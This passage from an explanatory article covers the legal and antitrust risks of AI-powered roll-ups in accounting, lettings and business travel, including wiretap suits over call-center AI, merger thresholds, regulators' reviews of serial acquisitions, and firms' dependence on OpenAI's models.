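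Recording calls creates another legal risk. California lets people claim $5,000 for each violation of its wiretapping law. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge allowed a suit over Google's call center AI to proceed because Google was allegedly able to use information from the calls for its own purposes. The ruling didn't decide whether Google broke the law, but it gives call center companies a reason to tell callers who is listening and to limit what their AI suppliers can do with the recordings.

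### When many small purchases add up

US companies must notify the antitrust agencies before a merger only if it is large enough. The main threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million. Current buys firms with revenue of $15 million to $20 million. Firms like these usually sell for about one year's revenue, which is far below the threshold. A buyer could therefore acquire every sizable accounting firm in a city without filing a notice.

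The agencies can still challenge these purchases. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, they may examine a series of acquisitions as a whole. The Federal Trade Commission took this approach in 2023 when it sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners and Welsh Carson, the private equity firm that created the company. The commission alleged that U.S. Anesthesia Partners had bought more than a dozen anesthesia practices in Texas and then raised prices.

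The case also shows the limits of this approach. The lawsuit came about a decade after the purchases began. In 2024, a judge dismissed Welsh Carson from the case because it held only a minority stake by then, though the claims against the anesthesia company continued. Welsh Carson later settled with the agency and agreed to limit its role on the company's board. A venture investor with a minority stake in a roll-up might likewise escape a lawsuit over what the roll-up did.

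The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can look at smaller deals. Firms generally don't have to notify it of a purchase, but it can review one if the target's UK revenue is above £100 million. It can also review a purchase if the two firms together supply at least a quarter of a service in a substantial part of the country and one of them has UK revenue above £10 million. The CMA can investigate a whole market without waiting for a merger, as it did with vets after large groups' share of practices had grown from about a tenth to more than half. In October 2025, it provisionally found that these groups charged 16.6% more on average than independent vets.

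No AI roll-up in accounting or lettings is close to that position nationally. Current's revenue is about 0.3% of the $145 billion accounting sector that Flybridge described. Dwelly's 17,000 properties are about 0.4% of the 4.7 million privately rented homes in England. Local shares could matter much sooner. In a town where agents manage 2,000 homes, a company that bought two agencies with 300 homes each would have 30% of the market. Landlords could still hire an agent from the next town or manage the homes themselves, however.

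Long Lake is the exception because it bought Amex GBT, which was already large. The US Justice Department sued in January 2025 to stop Amex GBT from buying its competitor CWT, arguing that the deal would harm competition in business travel. The CMA cleared the deal that March, and the Justice Department dropped its case in July. Long Lake's purchase didn't combine two big travel companies, but any further deal it makes in business travel would start from a much larger market share than Current or Dwelly has.

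### One supplier behind many firms

A software fault at an AI roll-up can also give many clients the same error. When thousands of accountants work separately, their mistakes mostly differ. If an update caused Tax AI to misread one form on 5% of the 7,000 returns in the pilot, 350 clients could have the same error. The stored drafts and citations should make those returns easier to find and correct than they would be at 30 unconnected firms, but only if somebody notices the pattern.

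Current's firms also depend on OpenAI, which helped build Tax AI and owns part of Thrive Holdings. Owning shares gives OpenAI some reason to keep its prices low, but not much if the stake is small. If OpenAI owned 5% of Thrive Holdings and charged the group an extra $1 million, it would lose only about $50,000 through its shares. Thrive Holdings is free to switch to another developer's models, but it would have to retest the software on thousands of returns, and its managers may hesitate to drop a part-owner.

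The dependence could eventually affect audits too, because Thrive Holdings and OpenAI are building audit tools. NASBA counts "technology dependency" among the signs that an investor that owns less than 20% of a company may still have significant influence over it. The AICPA's August draft gives more weight to an audit firm's dependence on other companies. If Current's auditors come to rely on OpenAI's tools, regulators may have to decide whether those auditors can still audit companies in which OpenAI holds a large stake.
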